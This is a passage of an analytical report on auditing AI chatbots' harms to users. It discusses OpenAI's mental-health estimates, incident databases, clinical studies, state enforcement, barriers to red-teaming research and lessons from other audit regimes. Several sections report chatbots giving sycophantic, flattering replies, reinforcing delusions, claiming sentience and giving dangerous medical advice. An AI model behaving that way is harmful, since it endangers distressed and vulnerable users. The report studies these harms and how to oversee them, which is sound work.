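| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 0.01 percent | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 0.05 percent | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 0.03 percent | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap because some users show more than one kind of sign. The suicide figure for messages covers more than the one for users, since it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

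The estimates give a rough count of the people a bad reply could hurt, but they don't prove that ChatGPT harmed any of them. Many would have been in crisis without it, and some may have got help because of it. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

OpenAI also explains that its software must allow some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Because these conditions are so rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. If only 0.05 percent of users were really planning suicide, and the software caught nine in ten of them but also flagged one in 1,000 of everyone else, it would flag 0.145 percent of users, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. If it raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true share would be 0.3 percent. The published figure could therefore reflect 400,000 people a week or 2.4 million, and OpenAI did not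 publish the error rates that would narrow the range.

An auditor with access to the logs could narrow the range with fairly little work by reading the conversations of 1,000 flagged users. About 310 would be genuine cases in the first scenario, and all 1,000 in the second. Missed cases are harder to find. Even if the software missed half of all genuine cases, the auditor would have to read the conversations of about 2,000 unflagged users to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

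OpenAI's figures on harmful answers are less informative than its figures on users. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65 percent in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't give the starting rate. A fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent would leave ten times as many bad replies as a fall from 1 percent to 0.35 percent.

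In OpenAI's difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77 to 91 percent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic, because the company built the new tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. The remaining 9 percent therefore should not be applied to 1.2 million people to estimate 108,000 bad replies a week.

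Choosing cases this way also makes progress look larger than it is. On the test for psychosis and mania, acceptable replies rose from 27 to 92 percent between two versions of GPT-5. A test built from the old model's failures will give that model a low score, and a new model that failed equally often but on different conversations would still score much higher. Part of the gain is probably real, since clinicians who compared more than 1,800 replies found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. But these clinicians came from a network that OpenAI had assembled, and they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

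No outside body appears to have checked the October 2025 estimates against the logs. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, complained in the New York Times that the company had given no figures for earlier months, so nobody could tell whether the problem was shrinking. Georgetown Law (2025) responded to the promises of OpenAI and other companies by calling for audits, independent evaluation and public disclosure. OpenAI later said it was showing more hotline resources to teenagers, but it did not give a comparable rate.

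Privacy makes such a check harder but probably doesn't rule it out. In the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. If one in 2,000 of them involved suicidal thoughts, the sample would contain about 10,000 such conversations, enough to estimate the rate of harmful answers quite precisely. But the publishers obtained the sample to look for copied articles and cannot simply pass it on to health researchers.

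### Incident databases

People who want to count AI harms often use public databases. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database from submitted reports, mostly press articles, and group reports of the same event under one entry. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to scan the news and group articles about incidents.

Incident databases depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. Journalists are much more likely to report a teenager's death after months of chatbot conversations than an adult's night in hospital after taking a chatbot's bad medical advice. Coverage also changes over time. If the press reported one in 100 chatbot injuries in one year and three in 100 the next, a database would show injuries tripling even if the actual number had stayed the same.

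Duplicates inflate the count, the opposite effect of missing cases. A death may make the news when it happens, when the family sues and when the company settles, and software can easily count the three differently worded stories as separate events. Entries also range in scale from a single death to the millions of sexualised images Grok generated.

A statistical method from wildlife research can sometimes use the overlap between two databases to estimate the total number of cases, including those missing from both. If one database had 40 chatbot injuries, the other had 50, and 20 appeared in both, the estimated total would be 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. But the method assumes that appearing in one database doesn't make a case more likely to appear in the other. Both databases draw on the same newspapers, so the estimate would be too low, perhaps by a lot.

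Neither database records how many people used the product safely, so neither can provide a rate of harm. An entry is only as reliable as the articles behind it, which often repeat a plaintiff's allegations. The databases can still help auditors decide what to test. Someone auditing a companion app, for example, can look up problems reported with similar apps and write test conversations to match. Laws that require companies to report incidents could reduce the dependence on press coverage.

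### Donated conversations, trials and health records

Users can download their own ChatGPT history and give it to researchers without OpenAI's permission. Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About 15 percent of the users' messages showed signs of delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages.

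The study is some of the best available evidence about how such conversations develop, because it covers whole relationships with a chatbot rather than excerpts chosen by a lawyer or journalist. But many of the 19 participants came from a support group for people with this experience, so the study can't show how often chatbots behave this way with other users. It also has no comparison group. Researchers could ask other heavy users to donate their logs, and check whether claims of sentience were any less common among people who came to no harm. People who have died can't donate their logs, so evidence about the most serious cases has to come from their families and the courts.

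Trials avoid some of these problems by assigning people to groups at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and assigned them different kinds of conversation and either text or voice. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one.

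A chatbot can also relieve symptoms of mental illness. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more in the Therabot group. Staff supervised the conversations, so the result is only weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots used without supervision.

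Both trials were much too small to detect rare injuries. If 0.15 percent of people show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a group of 981 would include one or two of them.

In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whom chatbot use might have harmed, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be higher, because doctors don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, or lower, because a note that a patient talked to ChatGPT about a delusion does not show that ChatGPT made it worse.

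Health records usually don't include the patient's conversation with the model. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man who went to hospital with bromide poisoning and psychosis. After consulting ChatGPT about giving up table salt, he had replaced it with sodium bromide for three months. The poisoning was beyond doubt, but the doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not establish what ChatGPT had told him. When they put a similar question to an older version, it mentioned bromide but also said that context mattered. He could therefore have received such advice, but the test doesn't show that he did. With his consent and OpenAI's help, an auditor might have settled the question by reading the transcript.

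### The attorneys general's letter

US officials cited the bromide case, among other injuries, when they asked AI companies to accept outside scrutiny. In a letter of December 9, 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states and territories told 13 companies that chatbots' "sycophantic and delusional" replies endangered the public (Attorneys General, 2025). They used "sycophantic" for replies that seek the user's approval, for example by flattering people or confirming their doubts. *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2025) lists the deaths they cited, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California.

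The letter says generative AI "has caused" serious harm, but most of its examples come from news stories, and its long list of disturbing conversations with children comes largely from tests by an advocacy group. The only court document it cites for a death is the preliminary order in the Garcia case. This evidence is ample reason to investigate, but no official body had established that a chatbot caused any of the deaths in the letter.

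The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by January 16, 2026. One was to submit their models to independent third-party audits that state and federal regulators could review. Another was to let academics and civil society groups evaluate systems before release, without retaliation, and publish the findings without the company's approval. That would be a broader right to publish than METR has had inside AI companies.

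Some of the attorneys general's other requests would do more to uncover injuries. They asked companies to log incidents publicly, publish statistics on complaints and directly notify users who had seen potentially harmful replies. Notification could be especially valuable. If a company wrote to all 1,200 people who had received dangerous advice in a month and invited them to contact an independent researcher, some of those who had come to harm would probably reply. This would identify people whom no journalist or lawyer had heard of, though it would not give an unbiased rate of injury.

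None of the first public replies accepted the request for audits. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that OpenAI was reviewing the letter and shared the officials' concerns. Perplexity said that it led the industry in making AI more accurate, while Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment.

In June 2026 several states sent OpenAI a subpoena about the safety of its users, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI said it would respond constructively. A subpoena can give officials the kind of outside-the-box access that auditors have to negotiate for, although what they obtain usually stays confidential unless it appears in a lawsuit.

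Florida sued OpenAI the same month, and eight more states followed on October 14. Six of the nine states had signed the letter. The eight allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

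As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. A state could probably win on that charge by comparing what the company told the public with what its own tests and complaint files showed. It might never have to prove that a particular conversation injured a particular person.

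## Surveys of who can audit and what goes untested

The attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 wanted academics and civil society groups to be free to test models without retaliation. Audits can't find a harm that nobody tests for, so it matters who does the testing. Suppose a chatbot is 50 percent likely to have a fault that makes it give dangerous advice to distressed people who write in English, and equally likely to have such a fault in Kiswahili. The chance that someone tests it is 95 percent in English and 10 percent in Kiswahili, and a test of a faulty version has a 60 percent chance of leading to a published finding. If no finding appears, that is mildly reassuring about the English version, where the chance of a fault falls to 30 percent, but barely reassuring about the Kiswahili version, where it falls only to 48 percent.

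### Who the auditors are

The survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?* started from a list of 438 people at 189 organisations who did algorithmic audits or related work. Of the 152 who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit, and only 11 had done so as third parties. Ninety replies came from the US, while Africa, Asia and South America had one auditor each among the respondents. The researchers were based in the US and wrote to people in English, so they probably missed many auditors elsewhere.

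Few of these auditors were well placed to find people harmed by a system. Of the 43 who described what they lacked, 18 lacked adequate access to reports of harm after deployment, and 15 could not adequately reach people who had used the system. About a third did not know about incident reporting or did not include it in their audits. They also published little. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for links to their work, four supplied audit results, and several others cited confidentiality agreements. Auditors may therefore have found harms that are missing from the public record because of such agreements.

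Auditors' tools were also much better suited to measuring performance than to discovering harms. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 practitioners and sorted 390 tools by the stage of an audit they support. More than 180 help auditors set or manage standards and more than 115 measure performance, but only about 45 help them discover harms. About a dozen give controlled access to a company's models or data, and companies built three-quarters of those. Many of the tools predate the rise of chatbots, but the imbalance is still relevant because an auditor can't use a fairness toolkit to find out that users of a companion app are getting hurt.

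### Which harms get tested

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey for foundation models. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. It scores the reporting in seven categories from 0 to 3, where 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the test. Two people independently scored 390 of the items as a check.

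Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 and developers' reports 0.77. Part of that gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues collected the data. They found most third-party papers by searching for evaluations in each category and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so the data excluded outsiders who tested nothing, but developers who tested nothing scored 0. The scores also measure how fully a source describes a test, not how good the test was. Still, the low average for developers means that their reports usually leave these categories out.

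Sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets the most consistent attention. People at AI developers told Reuel and colleagues that companies worry about their reputations, which offensive replies can obviously damage. The working conditions of data labelers and content moderators get the least attention. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned these conditions, and third parties hardly covered them either.

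The average score for reporting on energy and emissions fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The mix of developers changed, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Technical difficulty can't be the main reason, since Meta's reports averaged 2.75 in this category. One interviewee said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Reporting on bias has also declined since 2022, though less steadily, and its average score rose again in the last quarter of the study.

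Outsiders can make up for some of these omissions, depending on where the evidence is.

| Category | What outsiders can do alone | What they need from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, sensitive content, unequal performance | Send prompts and grade the replies | Little, for a basic test |
| Privacy | Try to make the model reproduce personal data | Training data, to confirm where the text came from |
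| Energy and financial cost | Make rough estimates | Computing power used, and the location of the data centres |
| Data and moderation labour | Interview workers who come forward | How many people did which tasks, in which countries |

None of the seven categories covers injuries to users. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how a product uses a model. They also excluded evaluations by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, whose subjects, such as biological weapons, fell outside the study. Their study is therefore a poor guide to how often anyone tests companion apps on distressed people. It does show that outside testers concentrate on well-known models, mostly American and then Chinese, so an app built on an obscure model may never have had an outside test.

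### Languages and regions

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the framework published in November 2026, separates two kinds of control over a test. An evaluator with design authority decides what to test and how to score it. An evaluator with infrastructure authority controls the computers, money and model access the test needs. Three researchers applied these categories to 12 African projects, selected from more than 200 candidate sources, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

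Only two of the 12 projects had both kinds of control and a high degree of independence. One was a study by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, of speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. The other was a South African collection of tweets for testing whether models recognise sentiment. Both teams worked with models they could run themselves. By contrast, the African researchers who tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on science questions in six languages relied on free credits from OpenAI, where several of their co-authors worked. Infrastructure and independence are linked partly by definition, because the framework counts the ability to repeat a test as part of independence. Even so, the most independent evaluators were not testing the commercial chatbots that most people use.

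The same framework covers three joint tests by government AI safety institutes from ten members of an international network. In the third, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring instructions. Canada, a wealthy country, also has no recorded model runs in any of the three tests, so money can't fully explain this division of work. Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles, and the published reports may omit some of what they did.

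Kenya's contribution matters because questions translated from English do not test for local dangers. A model may refuse a translated request to write a phishing e-mail and still help with a scam that is common in Nairobi. In the earlier multilingual exercise, results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points between the two models tested. Models also sometimes gave part of a harmful answer along with a disclaimer.

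The automatic scorers in the third exercise disagreed with human reviewers 15 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which are also the languages that get the least outside scrutiny. If 10 percent of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and a scorer misclassifies 41 percent of harmful and harmless replies alike, the measured rate of harm will be 43 percent. If the true rate doubles to 20 percent, the measured rate rises only to 45 percent. An auditor who relied on such a scorer could test a language extensively and still learn little about how often the chatbot's replies in that language are harmful.

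### What stops outside researchers

An auditor testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice has to try to elicit it, which the terms of service for most leading models forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures. A suspension without a refund can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars and can also end unrelated work.

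Researchers also risk being sued, which is less likely but more frightening. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and Longpre and colleagues argue that a developer could apply it to researchers who use a model in unintended ways. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical barriers that protect copyrighted works. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

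A US federal court has ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the computer fraud law. But a journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said that courts were divided and that such work still carried legal risk. European researchers may be no safer. According to *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), an EU directive requires member states to criminalise attacks on computer systems but only suggests that they provide legal ways to look for security gaps.

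No one knows how many tests these risks have prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that this left out people who had already given up. Harrington and Vermeulen thought companies enforced their terms fairly rarely. The groups that tested chatbots with accounts posing as teenagers were evidently not deterred. Cautious researchers may also switch to a safer subject rather than stop, for example by studying mildly rude text instead of abusive images. The published work would then look plentiful but miss the worst harms. A survey could ask researchers which tests they had planned and dropped, and why.

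Cost is another obstacle. Finding a one-in-10,000 fault takes 30,000 queries. At two cents a conversation, that would cost $600 for one model in one language and $30,000 for five models in ten languages, not including pay for people to check the replies.

Companies offer free or cheaper access to some researchers, but they choose who gets it. Harrington and Vermeulen reported that applicants to OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes had to describe their research in advance, and that in 2024 they typically waited four to six weeks for a decision. Anthropic also donated credits to a US government research scheme, but not for research on model safety. A civil society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that the people companies admit are "usually the people who are willing to say nice things". That is one person's impression, and companies do have to ration free access somehow. The suspicion is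 hard to test because the selection process is secret, and rejected applicants may never learn why they were turned down.

None of the programmes that supported the African projects offered long-term access that renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish. A team that plans to retest a chatbot after each update therefore has to stay on good terms with the company.

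Governments can exclude auditors too. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively barred people who were not US nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under such a ban, foreign evaluators could not query the models even if Anthropic wanted to give them access.

### Safe harbours and flaw reporting

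Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers who test their models in good faith and follow company disclosure rules: not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and not to penalise their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The 23 authors include Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan, who are wary of restricting AI on weak evidence, so support for protecting researchers extends beyond people who expect a catastrophe.

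In return, researchers would have to test only the systems covered by the promise, avoid harming users, and stop and report if they came across someone's private data. They would also have to report flaws promptly and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not have the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues criticised Meta and Anthropic for reserving that decision for themselves, because researchers who embarrass a company can't count on it to judge them generously.

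The technical promise is harder to keep because a company's monitoring software picks up the same alarming messages from researchers and criminals. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for their accounts. Alternatively, companies could suspend accounts first and then offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review. Advance permission has a small precedent. At a public hacking event in 2023, several companies supplied connections designed not to ban people for inappropriate prompts, and the organisers restricted testing to secured laptops.

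Neither promise would protect a researcher from criminal prosecution, which a company can't waive. This matters most for image generators, because producing some images is a crime even as part of a test.

Protected researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called for a stronger system for third parties to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. The paper built on a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets supported the proposal on behalf of HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers. They argued that methods for handling software vulnerabilities could be adapted to flaws in AI.

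Coordinated disclosure would be especially useful for foundation models because an attack on one often works on others. Telling only one developer would leave the others exposed, while publishing immediately would help attackers target all of them. A coordinated report could reach every affected developer, and the makers of products built on their models, before the details became public.

However, the software model doesn't fully fit AI flaws, because they can be harder to reproduce. An engineer can often confirm a software bug by repeating a few steps, but a chatbot may give dangerous advice in only four conversations out of 100. If the company then tries the reported prompt ten times, there is a 66 percent chance (0.96^10) that it will see no failures even if the flaw remains. A useful report would therefore state the number of failures and attempts, and the company would have to repeat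 the test at a similar scale before declaring the flaw fixed. The company would also have to read the report, but when CCDH sent OpenAI 20 complaints about harmful replies, it received one answer in two weeks.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the safe-harbour proposal by extending its existing protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers and found that, by August 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had an explicit safe harbour for security research. That term mainly covers research on unauthorised access to accounts and data, so it doesn't clearly include tests of what a chatbot tells a distressed teenager.

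In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that does cover this kind of test. It applies to unintended outputs, ways around safeguards and a model's general behaviour. An organisation that adopts it promises not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and agrees to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls, so the maker of a companion app could adopt it but could not make the same promise on behalf of the developer of the underlying model. Adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne's announcement named no adopters. It mentioned Anthropic as a customer, which does not mean that Anthropic accepted the new terms.

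CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* describes narrower terms at Anthropic. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic expects researchers to test for the "sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability and to do only the minimum needed to prove it exists. That limit could hinder audits of a chatbot, though it is sensible for someone breaking into a database. A single dangerous reply proves the flaw exists, so if an auditor needs 1,000 conversations to estimate its frequency, the other 999 could count as excessive. Anthropic also tells researchers not to disclose a vulnerability without notice from the company, though it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. OpenAI invites outsiders to apply to its network of testers, then decides which of them to use and for what, in some cases for only five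 to ten hours a year.

Governments have done less to protect research on AI safety than security research. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, and the department had not provided the clarification HackerOne wanted. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act only encourages member states to shield security researchers from prosecution and civil liability.

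Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found that none contained a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, but could still affect research indirectly. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". A developer worried about that duty might block anyone whose requests resemble an attack, including a researcher checking a hospital's defences.

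### Misuse, privacy and trade secrets

The strongest argument against safe harbours is that they may protect people who misuse models. OpenAI and Microsoft have caught a hacking group by monitoring its members' prompts, and a group like that could claim to be a research team. Real researchers may also pose a risk. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

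Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, judged afterwards, so a malicious user would remain as exposed to legal action as before. This is convincing for the legal promise, because criminals are unlikely to wait for a company's permission and a company loses little by giving up its right to sue honest researchers. It is less convincing for the technical promise, because instructions for making a pathogen can't be taken back once a user is found to have acted in bad faith.

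Whether auditors should be vetted in advance probably depends on what the test could release. An auditor who persuades a companion chatbot to give dangerous advice to a fictional teenager has endangered nobody, so the company can safely leave the account open and review the work later. For tests involving biological weapons, it seems reasonable to require advance vetting by someone other than the company. A single rule for both would either expose the public to the worst misuse or restrict tests of companion chatbots almost as tightly as tests involving biological weapons.

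Privacy is a weaker objection to safe harbours than to wider access. A researcher who sends prompts from a test account usually sees only the model's replies, and the proposed rules cover accidental leaks. An auditor who wants to know whether real users were harmed needs to see their conversations, and protection from account bans doesn't provide those conversations or the users' consent.

Companies can similarly cite trade secrets, since a competitor could pose as an auditor and collect thousands of replies to train its own model. That is a reason to vet people who want unusually large numbers of queries, but a safe harbour does not oblige a company to reveal its training data or its costs. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers kept training data private because of legal and reputational risks as well as competition. While the data stays secret, an outsider can't tell whether a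 company is protecting a valuable method or hiding that it used data unlawfully.

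## What makes auditors report accurately

An auditor with wide access and a sound method can still write a false report. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client to someone more lenient. Economists have run an experiment on how much this incentive distorts audits of factories, but nobody has run one on audits of AI models.

### The trial in Gujarat

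*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The written safeguards looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report.

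Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Under this system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants, and the researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system.

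| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20 percent of them unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings match the repeats |

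Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73 percent as just within it (at 75 to 100 percent of the limit). The colleges found 59 percent of plants over the limit and 19 percent just within it. Across all pollutants, about 85 percent of the auditors' readings were within the limits, compared with 56 percent of the colleges' readings.

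The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. A rough calculation from these results suggests that at most 66 percent of the readings auditors reported as within the limit actually were under the old system, compared with at most 92 percent under the new one. A regulator who had assumed that 56 percent of all readings were within the limits would have learned very little from the old audits.

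Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the new system, in which the plant no longer chose and paid its auditor. The improvement therefore came from the same firms behaving differently, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which often threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit tenfold, or cut off their power, but rarely did so to plants slightly over the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour where a plant expected someone to act on them.

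The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part helped, but the change took effect at the same time for every plant in the new system. Some reports were still false. Over a longer period, the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### What carries over to AI

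The lesson about choosing and paying auditors applies best to AI companies. A company that picks its own assessors has the same power over them as a plant in Gujarat that picks its own auditors, even if it doesn't pay them. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but worry about future invitations affected its report on the Hugging Face attack, so an invitation can evidently influence an evaluator much as a fee does.

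The trial also shows that access alone does not ensure accurate reporting. Gujarat's auditors could sample the chimneys and drains, but many still reported figures that bore little relation to the plants' actual pollution.

Repeating a random share of the auditors' work is harder for AI than for pollution, because pollution has an agreed measure and AI harm does not. Two teams that sample the same drain a few days apart should get similar results, but two teams that test a chatbot may write different conversations and disagree about which replies are dangerous. Even if they use the same 1,000 conversations and the same standard, one may count 12 dangerous replies and the other 20. A gap that large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time, so it would be poor evidence that the first team had hidden anything.

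Checks could still work for the parts of an AI audit that have a definite answer. If the auditor keeps the prompts and replies and records the model's version, a second team can regrade a random sample and look for invented or missing results. Paying auditors for accuracy would be riskier because, where there is no agreed measure, the bonus would go to those who agreed with the second team. An auditor who found a danger that the second team had missed would lose the bonus.

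There are also too few leading AI developers for a trial on this scale. Regulators could run one on the far more numerous companies that build products on foundation models, such as companion apps. It would probably measure what the apps tell people and not what happens to them afterwards. The Gujarat trial had the same limit, since it measured emissions and not illness.

### New York City's hiring law

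New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. The result is the group's "impact ratio". If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

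For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18. Nobody can say how many of the other 373 were breaking the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether its tool influences hiring enough to be covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up message, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

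The audits that employers published looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers may also have published only the flattering results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit, because the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. Published audits can therefore mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. New York left publication to the employer, whereas Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator.

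*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found a larger set of 116 audits and reported less favorable results, with 53 percent of the audits having at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single one below 0.8 places the audit in the 53 percent.

In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor calculated the ratios without some applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, but rejects another 20 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 20 are women, the true ratio is 0.75 (45/120 divided by 0.5). Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under similarly extreme assumptions, and 28 percent could if the missing applicants resembled the others.

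The law also lets auditors use artificial data when there are too few real applicants, and some auditors gave invented applicants random scores. Random scores give every large group about the same chance of selection, so such an audit would clear any tool, however biased.

The city did little to catch such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city agency responsible had examined 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but three-quarters of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

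The comptroller rechecked the agency's work, as Gujarat's engineering colleges had rechecked the auditors' work, and found a similar gap. Paying auditors centrally and assigning them at random would have helped with only some of New York's problems. Those changes would not have stopped employers from declaring themselves exempt or kept honest auditors from calculating wrong ratios from wrong data. A ratio for a whole group also cannot identify any applicant who lost a job because of the tool.

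### The HireVue audit

A company can also make a narrow audit look like a broad one. HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. In 2020 it hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one use of its ready-made tests, in which the software ranked early-career candidates. The lowest-ranked were rejected, and some of the others went to a human reviewer.

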